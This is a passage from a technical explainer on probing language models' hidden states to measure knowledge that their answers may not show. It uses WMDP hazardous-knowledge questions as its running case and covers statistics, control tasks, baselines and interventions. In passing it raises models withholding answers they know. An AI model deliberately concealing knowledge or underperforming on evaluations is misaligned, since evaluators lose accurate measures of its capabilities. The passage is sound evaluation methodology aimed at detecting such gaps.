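Gekhman and colleagues avoid this with *knowledge-aware* training. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it chose the most probable token at each step, and used that answer as the correct example. They then sampled 200 more answers with extra randomness and picked a wrong one as the incorrect example. Since each question supplies one answer of each kind, recognising familiar questions doesn't help the probe. Using only known questions also helps because, if the model doesn't know an answer, its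 hidden states may hold nothing that separates right from wrong, and the probe can then only memorise the labels. Gekhman and colleagues present these problems as possible risks and did not test whether they would have affected the results.

The method works less well on multiple-choice questions, because a model can get them right by luck. Suppose each question has four options, and a model knows 40 percent of the answers and guesses the rest. It will guess a quarter of the remaining 60 percent correctly, which brings its total to 55 percent. About 27 percent of the questions that pass the filter will therefore be lucky guesses. Gekhman and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their questions asked for names that are hard to guess. On WMDP, an evaluator could shuffle the options several times and keep only the questions that the model gets right every time.

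### Which score to report

For pairs from multiple-choice questions, the most useful score is average K*, because it can be compared directly with the model's accuracy. Average K* is the share of questions on which the probe ranks the correct option first. Studies of true-or-false statements often report AUC, which doesn't require a cutoff, but a probe can raise its AUC by telling easy questions from hard ones.

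A result from Ye and colleagues shows why the choice matters. Rare facts scored 84 percent in the hidden states and 54 percent in the answers, but the 84 percent is the average probability that the probe gave to correct answers. A probe that could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and gave 0.84 to all of them, would get the same score.

Ye and colleagues also trained a classifier that scores all four options and picks the highest, which allows a fairer comparison. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 75.7 percent of the rare facts, against 53.6 percent for the model's answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79.4 and 68.2 percent. These gaps are smaller than in the headline figures. They may still be somewhat inflated, because the model's accuracy is an average over 11 answers, ten of which the researchers sampled at random.

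### How many questions are enough

WMDP has 408 chemistry questions, so an even split leaves 204 for testing. The usual 95 percent interval for an accuracy p measured on n questions is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 204, the standard error is 0.035 and the interval is about 7 points either way, so a measured accuracy of 50 percent is compatible with a true accuracy of 43 to 57 percent. The interval would be about 4 points either way with half of the biology questions and about 3 with half of the cybersecurity questions.

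Suppose the probe gets 112 of the 204 chemistry questions right (54.9 percent) and the model gets 96 right (47.1 percent). If the two had answered different sets of questions, the interval for the 7.8-point difference would run from about −2 to 18 points, and the evaluator couldn't rule out that there was no difference. But they answered the same questions, and an imaginary breakdown shows why this helps:

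| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 86 | 26 |
| **Probe wrong** | 10 | 82 |

On 168 questions the probe and the model were both right or both wrong, so these questions contribute nothing to the difference. Only the other 36 do. If the probe and the model were equally good, each of those 36 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the difference is now

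(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b is the 26 questions that only the probe got right and c is the 10 that only the model got right. This gives 7.8 points plus or minus 5.7, or roughly 2 to 13 points.

Pairing narrows the interval because the probe and the model tend to get the same questions wrong. If they had disagreed on 104 questions instead of 36, with the same totals, the paired interval would have been as wide as the unpaired one. In a related test, Gekhman and colleagues divided each test set into about 50 groups of questions, calculated K for both methods in each group, and checked whether the differences were consistent.

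None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from the choice of training questions. A different 204 training questions would have produced a different probe, so the evaluator should repeat the split several times and report how much the result varies.

### Splitting by topic, source or organism

Most studies assign questions to the training and test sets at random, which hides any shortcut that works in both sets. Suppose several questions come from one paper on baker's yeast, and the correct option often names the yeast. A probe could learn to favour options that mention it. With a random split, some of these questions end up in the test set, and the probe can get them right even if the model has no knowledge of yeast. If the evaluator keeps all the yeast questions in one set, this shortcut no longer raises the test score.

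Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, because their definition requires keeping the tested facts out of training. For the questions about marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa.

A random split can make a probe look better at generalizing than it is, as Gurnee and Tegmark found with Llama-2-70B. Their error score for a place is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own prediction is. A perfect score is 0 and guessing gives 0.5. With a random split, the error was 0.071 for places around the world and 0.262 for New York City. When they left a whole country or borough out of the training set and tested on it, the errors rose to 0.164 and 0.433. For the death dates of historical figures, leaving out a whole century made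 almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119).

Gurnee and Tegmark had suspected that the model might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe might learn each country's location from its labels. With a random split, such a probe would place every town near the centre of its country and look fairly accurate. The probes still beat guessing on countries left out of their training, but they often put places in the right direction at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the probes had partly memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into real ones. The New York result was close to guessing, so it is much weaker evidence that the model has a map of the city.

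Other researchers split the data by what the examples have in common. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* held out one pair of topics at a time so that its probes couldn't succeed by memorising words. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) used hidden states to predict the brain activity of people following a story. Because neighbouring moments of a story resemble each other, the study held out whole blocks of time.

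In biology, an evaluator could group questions by organism or source paper. In chemistry, Li and colleagues describe five broad stages of misuse, from obtaining materials to deployment, and the evaluator could hold out one stage at a time. If the questions were split evenly among the stages, each test would have about 82 questions and an interval of ±11 points. Rotating through all five stages would test every question once and narrow the interval for overall accuracy to about ±5 points.

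That figure assumes the questions are independent, but questions from the same source rarely are. If the 204 test questions came from about 40 papers, and results on questions from the same paper had a correlation of 0.2, the 7-point interval would widen to about 9 points. The evaluator can account for this by resampling whole papers instead of single questions when calculating the interval.

A probe may score lower on a held-out topic because it relied on shortcuts or because the hidden states contain less information for it to find. Garg (2026) demonstrates the second case in *How High Is 0.6?*, using small transformers trained on a statistical task where he could calculate the best possible score. When he changed the data, the share of variation that his probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the best possible score fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe was therefore recovering about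 as much of the available information as before. Nobody can calculate that ceiling for chemistry questions, but an evaluator can train a second probe with some questions from the held-out topic included and test both probes on the rest of that topic. If the second probe does much better, either the first missed something that the hidden states contain or the second learned a shortcut specific to that topic. If both do equally badly, the model may know less about the topic.

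## Checking that the probe reads the model's knowledge

Suppose an evaluator follows these steps, and the probe picks the correct option on 55 percent of the chemistry test questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The model may well know some chemistry, but the probe could also reach 55 percent in ways that have little to do with what the model knows.

The probe might have learned the task from its labels, using the hidden states only as a copy of the text. It might be picking up cues in the wording, or the hidden states might encode something that correlates with correctness, such as how familiar a name is. If the question writers filled the wrong options with obscure gases, a probe that preferred "carbon dioxide" to "krypton" would often be right.

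Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided trained probes because of such problems. They compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes from different parts of a model share. This removes the risk that the answers come from the probe rather than the model, but it can't show whether the model knows a particular fact. Measuring that requires labels for the correct answers, and therefore also requires controls.

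### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They then built a *control task* by assigning one random tag to each word in the vocabulary. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test texts counts as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because the researchers invented them, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

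*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, of which 900 also occur in the training text. A probe that memorises perfectly gets those 900 right on the control task. If it also guesses 10 of the other 100 correctly, its control accuracy is 91 percent. If the same probe scores 97 percent on the real tags, its selectivity is only 6 points, and that score is weak evidence about the model because the probe does almost as well on meaningless labels. A less flexible probe might also score 97 percent on the real tags but only 70 percent on the control task. Its selectivity is 27 points, so memorising words is a less likely explanation of its score.

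Hewitt and Liang's own results looked much like this:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one, which is a good argument for linear probes. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it made this network slightly less selective. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang suggest comparing them to craftspeople, whose results depend on both their materials and their skill.

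However, selectivity also depends on the representation being probed. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored 96.6 percent on the real tags, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4 points). Its control accuracy must therefore have fallen from 71.2 to 65.2 percent, although the probe was the same. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the second layer making it harder to tell which word a hidden state came from. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this as a general objection to crediting control accuracy to the probe. Its new probing method scored 74.5 percent on a control task, so it looked like the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

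### When every test question is new

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the same words occur in the training and test texts. A WMDP question normally occurs only once. If the evaluator gives each question a random letter, a probe can't predict the test questions' letters from those of the training questions, so every probe scores about 25 percent however much it can memorise. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus 25 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, defines a control task only as random labels on the inputs, and a control task of that kind can't reveal memorisation when the probe is tested on new questions.

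Shuffling the labels is still useful for checking the procedure. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tested geographic knowledge, and compared its probes with the average of ten runs on shuffled labels. For numerical predictions it reported

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error / error with shuffled labels)

so a probe that misses by 400 km on average, against 1,600 km with shuffled labels, scores 0.75. An evaluator using WMDP can shuffle the training labels, repeat every step, and score the result against the real test answers. A result well above 25 percent would point to a fault, such as choosing the layer on the test questions, or to a test set in which one letter is correct more often than the others.

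Random labels show what a probe can memorise only if the evaluator attaches them to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used the position of a hidden state in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predicted which hidden states would work when the researchers patched them in. States from early positions worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded that of this second control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone did not explain their success.

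*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a clean result. It trained control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences, which preserved any link between label and position. On one task, the control probes scored about 24 percent, which is what position alone would give, while the real probes reached 100 percent.

In a WMDP test, the recurring feature could be the topic, the source paper or the wording of an option, such as "carbon dioxide", which might appear in a dozen questions. The evaluator can label each distinct option "correct" or "incorrect" at random, use that label wherever the option appears, and see whether a probe learns the labels. If it does, it could also learn from the real labels that "carbon dioxide" is usually correct. To check whether it has done so, the evaluator can shuffle the correct answers among questions on the same topic that share a set of options.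 A probe trained on the shuffled version can learn which answers are most often correct for each topic, but not which question each answer belongs to.

The risk that a probe learns the task from its labels is probably smaller for factual questions than for grammar. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on about 950,000 labelled words, which covered most of the vocabulary in the test. But learning the answer to the vinegar question doesn't help a probe identify the gas that makes up most of the air. A probe can't learn much chemistry from a few hundred labelled questions, though it can learn the habits of the people who wrote them.

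### Measuring information instead of accuracy

Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate what a representation encodes from what the probe learns. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that no such separation exists. They define the aim of probing as estimating the *mutual information* between the labels T and the representations R:

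I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label, in bits, before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. A probe's prediction error puts an upper limit on H(T | R), so a better probe always gives a better estimate. On this view, evaluators should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the best method for a control task is a lookup table of words and their tags. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

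Instead of control tasks, one can use *control functions*, which compare a representation with a cruder version of itself. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty about a word's tag, H(T), was 3.61 bits. The hidden states of BERT, a language model from 2018, reduced this to 0.23 bits, while fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, reduced it to 0.39. BERT's use of context therefore removed only another 0.16 bits of uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did no better than fastText.

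Pimentel and colleagues also prove that hidden states can't contain more information about the labels than the original sentence does. This is a serious problem for measuring knowledge. Given the facts of chemistry, the text of the vinegar question determines its answer. In this sense, the hidden states of a model that knows no chemistry also contain the answer, so long as the text can be recovered from them. A powerful enough probe with enough labelled questions could learn the chemistry and work out the answer. A model that knows the answer differs in that its hidden states make the answer easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers have ease of extraction in mind, and call for a rigorous definition of it.

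Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one. Imagine that Alice has a set of hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 1/4 costs 2 bits and one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit. They start without a trained probe. Alice sends the first batch of labels at full price, both train a probe on that batch, and she uses it to send the next batch more cheaply. With 400 four-option questions, the costs might be:

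| Questions sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 51–100 | 50 | 1.6 | 80 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.9 | 180 |
| **All** | | | **480** |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 800 bits. The fewer examples a probe needs to become accurate, the more it reduces this total. A probe that assigns high probability to wrong labels can raise the total above 800 bits.

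Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large network as the probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 percent) than for the real ones (93.7 percent). But the description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 173,000 for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten versions of the probe they tried on this layer, while description length was never shorter for the random tags.

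For a knowledge evaluation, description length seems a better measure than mutual information, because it penalises a probe that has to learn the subject itself. But it doesn't show why the labels are easy to predict. If the correct option were always the longest, a probe would learn this quickly and the description length would be short.

### Text baselines

The simplest test for cues in the wording is to train a classifier on the text of the questions, without the model, using the same labels and the same split as the probe. A word-count classifier applies logistic regression to the counts of words and word pairs in each text. A stronger baseline uses a separate *text encoder*, a smaller network that turns a passage into one vector. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should also train a classifier on the options with the question removed. If it beats guessing, the options contain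 cues to the answer.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Structured but Silent* how much difference such baselines can make. They studied requests to an AI assistant. Each request had three yes-or-no labels for whether it needed outside information, processing of that information, and a change in the world, such as a booking. They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right, so random guessing would score 12.5 percent.

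They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The answer is already in the request, but the title suggests that the assistant needs to look up live stock figures.

| Method | Main set | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
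| Word counts plus short letter sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Text encoder (E5) | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The probe's 94.0 percent is less impressive given that counting words gets 83.3 percent. On the misleading requests, the probe's lead over word counts doubled from 11 points to 22, which is better evidence that it detects something beyond surface wording. But its own score fell by more than 33 points, so it evidently relied on some of the same cues as the word counts. Probes on three other models gave similar results.

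When Choo and colleagues showed Llama four examples and asked it to classify the main set itself, it got 68.0 percent right. They describe the 26-point gap between the probe and these answers as information that is "structured but silent". But the word-count classifier, which had no access to Llama, was 15 points more accurate than Llama's answers. Much of the gap may therefore come from the probe having 1,600 labelled examples while Llama had four. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods had different kinds of access, and that other prompts or training might have drawn out the same labels. The labels also concern what a request needs rather than specialist knowledge, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence about what models know of chemistry or biology.

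An evaluator can create a similar stress test from WMDP by keeping only the questions that the text baselines get wrong. A probe that relies on the same cues will do badly on these questions, while guessing will still get 25 percent. If the baselines get 40 percent of the 204 chemistry questions right, 122 questions remain, and the 95 percent interval for the probe's accuracy extends about 9 points either way.

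A text encoder's results need careful interpretation, because the encoder was also trained on a lot of text and may have learned some chemistry. If it scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no longer good evidence about the model's knowledge. The model could still have that knowledge, though, since both may have learned it.

### Other models as baselines

A *randomly initialised copy* has the same design as the model under test, but its weights are random instead of trained. Its hidden states contain nothing the model learned, but they still depend on the text, so a probe can use them to recognise words and their order.

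Probes do surprisingly well on such copies. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy from a network whose upper layers were untrained, compared with 97.2 percent from ELMo's first layer. Voita and Titov found a larger gap on tasks that depend more on context. For example, a probe classifying the relation between two words scored 75.2 percent with the trained model and 69.1 percent with a random one. In both studies, the random networks kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so they still contained some learned information. An evaluator should decide whether to randomise these vectors too, and report the choice.

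Scoring higher on a trained model than on a random copy is weak evidence that a probe reads knowledge of chemistry. The trained model also represents grammar, tone and the plausibility of a sentence, all of which might help the probe pick the right option. A stricter baseline is a model that has learned language but not chemistry, ideally one with the same design and the same training data apart from the chemistry. The evaluator fits a new probe to each model with the same procedure, then compares their scores on chemistry and on an unrelated subject. Suppose the original model's probe scores 55 percent on chemistry and the baseline's scores 35, but both score 60 percent on geography. The 20-point gap is then specific to chemistry. If there were also a 20-point gap on geography, the baseline model might be worse at everything.

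Few evaluators can afford to train a second large model. An early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) is a cheaper substitute, and some developers publish them. For example, Ai2 released 37 from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*). But an early checkpoint is also weaker at language, so the comparison with an unrelated subject matters even more.

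### Familiarity and other correlates

Text baselines and random copies won't detect a probe that reads familiarity, because familiarity is also something the model has learned. In Gekhman and colleagues' bus question, "BMW" is a far more familiar name than the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", so such a probe would rank the wrong answer first. On questions where the more familiar name is correct, the same probe would appear to read the model's knowledge.

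The evaluator can test this by making each answer correct in one question and wrong in others. Four school questions could share the options oxygen, hydrogen, carbon dioxide and nitrogen:

- Which gas forms when vinegar reacts with baking soda? (carbon dioxide)
- Which gas forms when zinc reacts with hydrochloric acid? (hydrogen)
- Which gas makes up most of the air? (nitrogen)
- Which gas do plants release during photosynthesis? (oxygen)

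A probe that scores answers by familiarity alone will rank the same gas first every time and get one question in four right. To do better, it has to use the relation between question and answer. That relation could still be just word association, since "baking soda" and "carbon dioxide" often appear together in ordinary text. Including wrong options that also often appear with the question's key words makes the test harder to pass by association.

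Another approach is to build a matched set of examples that should not show the effect. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, each of which separated sentences about one kind of moral concern from neutral ones. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). To test whether this overlap reflected a general difference between striking and bland sentences, he did the same for a set of non-moral concepts, and their average similarity was only 0.013. That makes the general explanation unlikely, but he notes that the moral probes might still share a response to emotional content.

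A matched set could consist of questions about made-up facts. The evaluator invents substances with realistic names, writes questions about them in the style of the real questions, and marks an arbitrary option as correct. Nobody can know these answers, so a probe that picks the marked options more often than chance must be detecting something other than knowledge. Other correlates, including the model's output margin, need their own tests. If the model may be withholding answers, any intention it has stated also needs a test.

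### Decodable information may go unused

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is readable. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses what it encodes by removing information from its hidden states. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then deleted the direction it relied on. For a probe with two labels and weights w, this changes each hidden state h to

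h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After this change, w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same output. But a new probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the process until a new linear probe did no better than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

Deleting directions can harm a model whatever they encode, so they also deleted an equal number of random directions as a control. BERT's original accuracy was about 94 percent:

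| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
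| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting information about 12 parts of speech hurt BERT's word prediction far more than deleting random directions did, which is convincing evidence that BERT uses that information. The starts and ends of phrases were also easy to decode, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was deleted. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on the information.

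The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall from 94 to 7 percent suggests. The procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting the same number at random lowered accuracy to 12 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, and the two kinds of deletion did exactly the same damage. Under Elazar and colleagues' own rule, equal damage is no evidence that the model uses the property.

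*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) distinguishes removing information from changing it. Changing it is a sharper test because the experimenter can predict which way the output should move. Marks and Tegmark use this kind of test when they change a hidden state's pattern from "true" to "false". One way to make the change is to subtract the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements.

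Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability to "correct" when shown the vinegar question with the answer "carbon dioxide". If the change cuts this to 30 percent, while equally large changes in random directions leave it near 90, later layers evidently respond to that direction. The direction might still represent agreement instead of truth. To find out, the evaluator can ask whether the answer is *incorrect*. Moving from "true" to "false" should then make the model more likely to say yes if the direction represents truth, and less likely if it represents agreement. A large change may produce hidden states that no ordinary text would, so an effect that appears only with large changes is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

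If an intervention has no effect, the model may not use the information, but there are other possible explanations:

- **The experimenter may have chosen the wrong layer.** When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting phrase boundaries had its greatest effect in the middle layers.
- **Later layers may restore the information.** After the researchers deleted the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.
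- **The information may survive in a nonlinear form.** The method deletes only what a linear probe can find.
- **The prompt may not call for the information.** A model that refuses the vinegar question can write "I can't help with that" without using the answer, so deleting the answer would leave the refusal unchanged.

A failed intervention is therefore evidence only that the model's output on those prompts doesn't depend on that direction at that layer. The model may still have the knowledge, and may be able to use it with another prompt or after more training. Information that a model represents but doesn't currently use is still a concern for an evaluator worried about misuse.

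| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the task from its labels | Random labels attached to recurring topics or options; a randomly initialised copy | The probe does about as well on the control as on the real task |
| The probe reads cues in the wording | Word counts, a text encoder, options without questions, misleading questions | A text baseline matches the probe, or the probe falls to guessing when the wording misleads |
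| The probe reads familiarity | The same answers, each correct in one question and wrong in others | The probe prefers the same answer whatever the question |
| The probe relies on general language ability | A model not trained on the domain | The gap between the models is no larger in the domain than in other subjects |
| The model doesn't use the information | Deleting or reversing the probe's direction, compared with random directions | The output changes no more than with random directions (this counts only against a claim of use) |

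## Comparing the probe with the model's own output probabilities

A probe can pass all these controls and beat the model's answers without finding hidden knowledge. An answer shows only which option scored highest, and the scores contain more information. Suppose an evaluator shows a model the vinegar question with each of the four gases in turn and asks whether that gas is correct. The model replies "yes" every time. But "yes" outscores "no" by 6 for carbon dioxide and by about 2 for each of the others, so anyone who can read the output scores can pick the right gas. To show hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it, a probe has to beat those scores as well as the answers.

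### A model that always answered yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether conclusions followed from given premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single change, usually an added or removed "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

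A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The conclusions came from 30 logical structures, and each test used a structure excluded from the probe's training data. A baseline that measured word overlap between premises and conclusion reached 0.759, and a text encoder reached 0.642.

Part of the probe's success came from the conclusions alone. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, probably because many of the altered sentences were implausible on their own. But when the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. This gap is better evidence that the model was checking whether the conclusions followed from the premises.

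The output margin between YES and NO, which requires no trained probe, had an AUC of 0.887. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the output scores. This overlap is less surprising because the output margin is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, so it works like a linear probe whose weights come from the model's own training.

### How a threshold hides a correct ranking

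When a model must answer YES or NO, it answers YES if the margin is above zero. Here are six invented conclusions:

| Valid? | Margin (YES minus NO) | Reply | Reply with the threshold at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 5.0 | YES | YES |
| yes | 4.2 | YES | YES |
| no | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| yes | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| no | 2.2 | YES | NO |
| no | 1.5 | YES | NO |

All six margins are positive, so the model always answers YES and gets three right. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.0 makes five of the six replies correct without changing the AUC, which depends only on the order of the margins.

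The average margin is 2.8 standard deviations above zero in this example and was 4.6 in the real experiment. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

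Prompting had much the same effect. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average margin fell to almost exactly zero and 81.4 percent of the model's own replies were correct, while the AUC barely changed. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy to 90.2 percent, about the same as the probe, which classified 89.8 percent of the conclusions correctly.

The threshold problem largely disappeared in bigger models:

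| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written replies | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this problem. The 95 percent interval for the advantage of the largest model's probe runs from just above zero to 0.019, so there is some evidence that the hidden states held a little extra information.

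Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful words as labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The base version of the smallest model already had the offset, so later training on human preferences did not create it.

### Letters need extra care

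In the other 30 combinations, the model had to reply with an arbitrary letter, such as "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. Reversing the scores would have given 0.97, so the model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters, an error that changing the threshold can't correct.

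WMDP also uses letters, and with four options an offset can distort the results more than in a yes-or-no task. Suppose a model always adds 2 points to the score of whatever is listed as "A". On the vinegar question it gives "A" (oxygen) 3.0 and "C" (carbon dioxide) 2.5, so it answers "A". Without the extra 2 points, oxygen would have scored 1.0, below carbon dioxide. The evaluator can correct for this by asking the question with the options in several orders and averaging each gas's scores across those orders. A probe should have to beat these corrected scores.

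### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues suggest comparing the probe with the margin to find out why a model's answers are uninformative:

| Diagnosis | Output margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | close to guessing | ranks well | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | close to guessing | close to guessing | nothing, on their account |

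"Concealed" describes where the information is and doesn't imply that the model is hiding it on purpose. A case can also combine concealment and miscalibration. The smallest model was mostly miscalibrated, but its probe's advantage of 0.076 counts as a small amount of concealment.

To check that the method doesn't find knowledge everywhere, the researchers asked the same model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. The wrong answers were the correct endpoints of other ants' walks, so the position alone didn't show whether an answer was correct. For walks of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, and the researchers classify this knowledge as absent. For walks of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The model again answered YES every time.

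The last two diagnoses hold only for the prompt tested. For example, a model that cannot track six moves silently may succeed if it writes out each position. The experiments also used artificial English text and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Most importantly for hazardous domains, the logic prompts contained everything needed to answer, so they tested reasoning rather than recall of stored facts.

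### When visible text gives the result away

The same researchers had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict whether they were correct. They compared these probes with a text classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels from keyword matching, the text classifier's AUC was 0.870 and the probe's was 0.856. The gap was larger when two stronger language models marked the answers instead. Under strict marking of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, the text classifier's AUC was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818.

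The explanation is that these models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so the mistakes were visible in the text. The labels were also a problem, because keyword matching marked 15.7 percent of the answers as correct, while strict marking accepted only 5.5 percent. Keyword labels partly depend on an answer's wording, so a probe that detects wording can appear to detect correctness.

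Villuri and colleagues conclude that experiments of this kind cannot show that a model knows more than it writes, but they leave open whether its hidden states contain more knowledge. They overstate their findings in the abstract when they write that text features reproduce published probing results, because they tested this only on their own logic task. The answers in *Inside-Out* were short names of people and companies, where length and completeness probably reveal much less about whether an answer is correct.

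### The gap depends on the subject

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compared probes with models' answers on eleven sets of questions. Its *knowledge probe* predicts the correct option from the model's hidden state at the last token before the answer. The researchers showed each question with the options in several orders, and used whichever of 32 prompt formats led the model to choose most evenly among the options. These steps remove much of the model's preference for particular letters.

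The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and the number of points by which the probe beat each of two models:

| Questions | Qwen's accuracy | Probe's gain, Qwen | Probe's gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| MMLU Humanities | 59.9 | +2.6 | +3.4 |
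| MMLU STEM (science and technology) | 65.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
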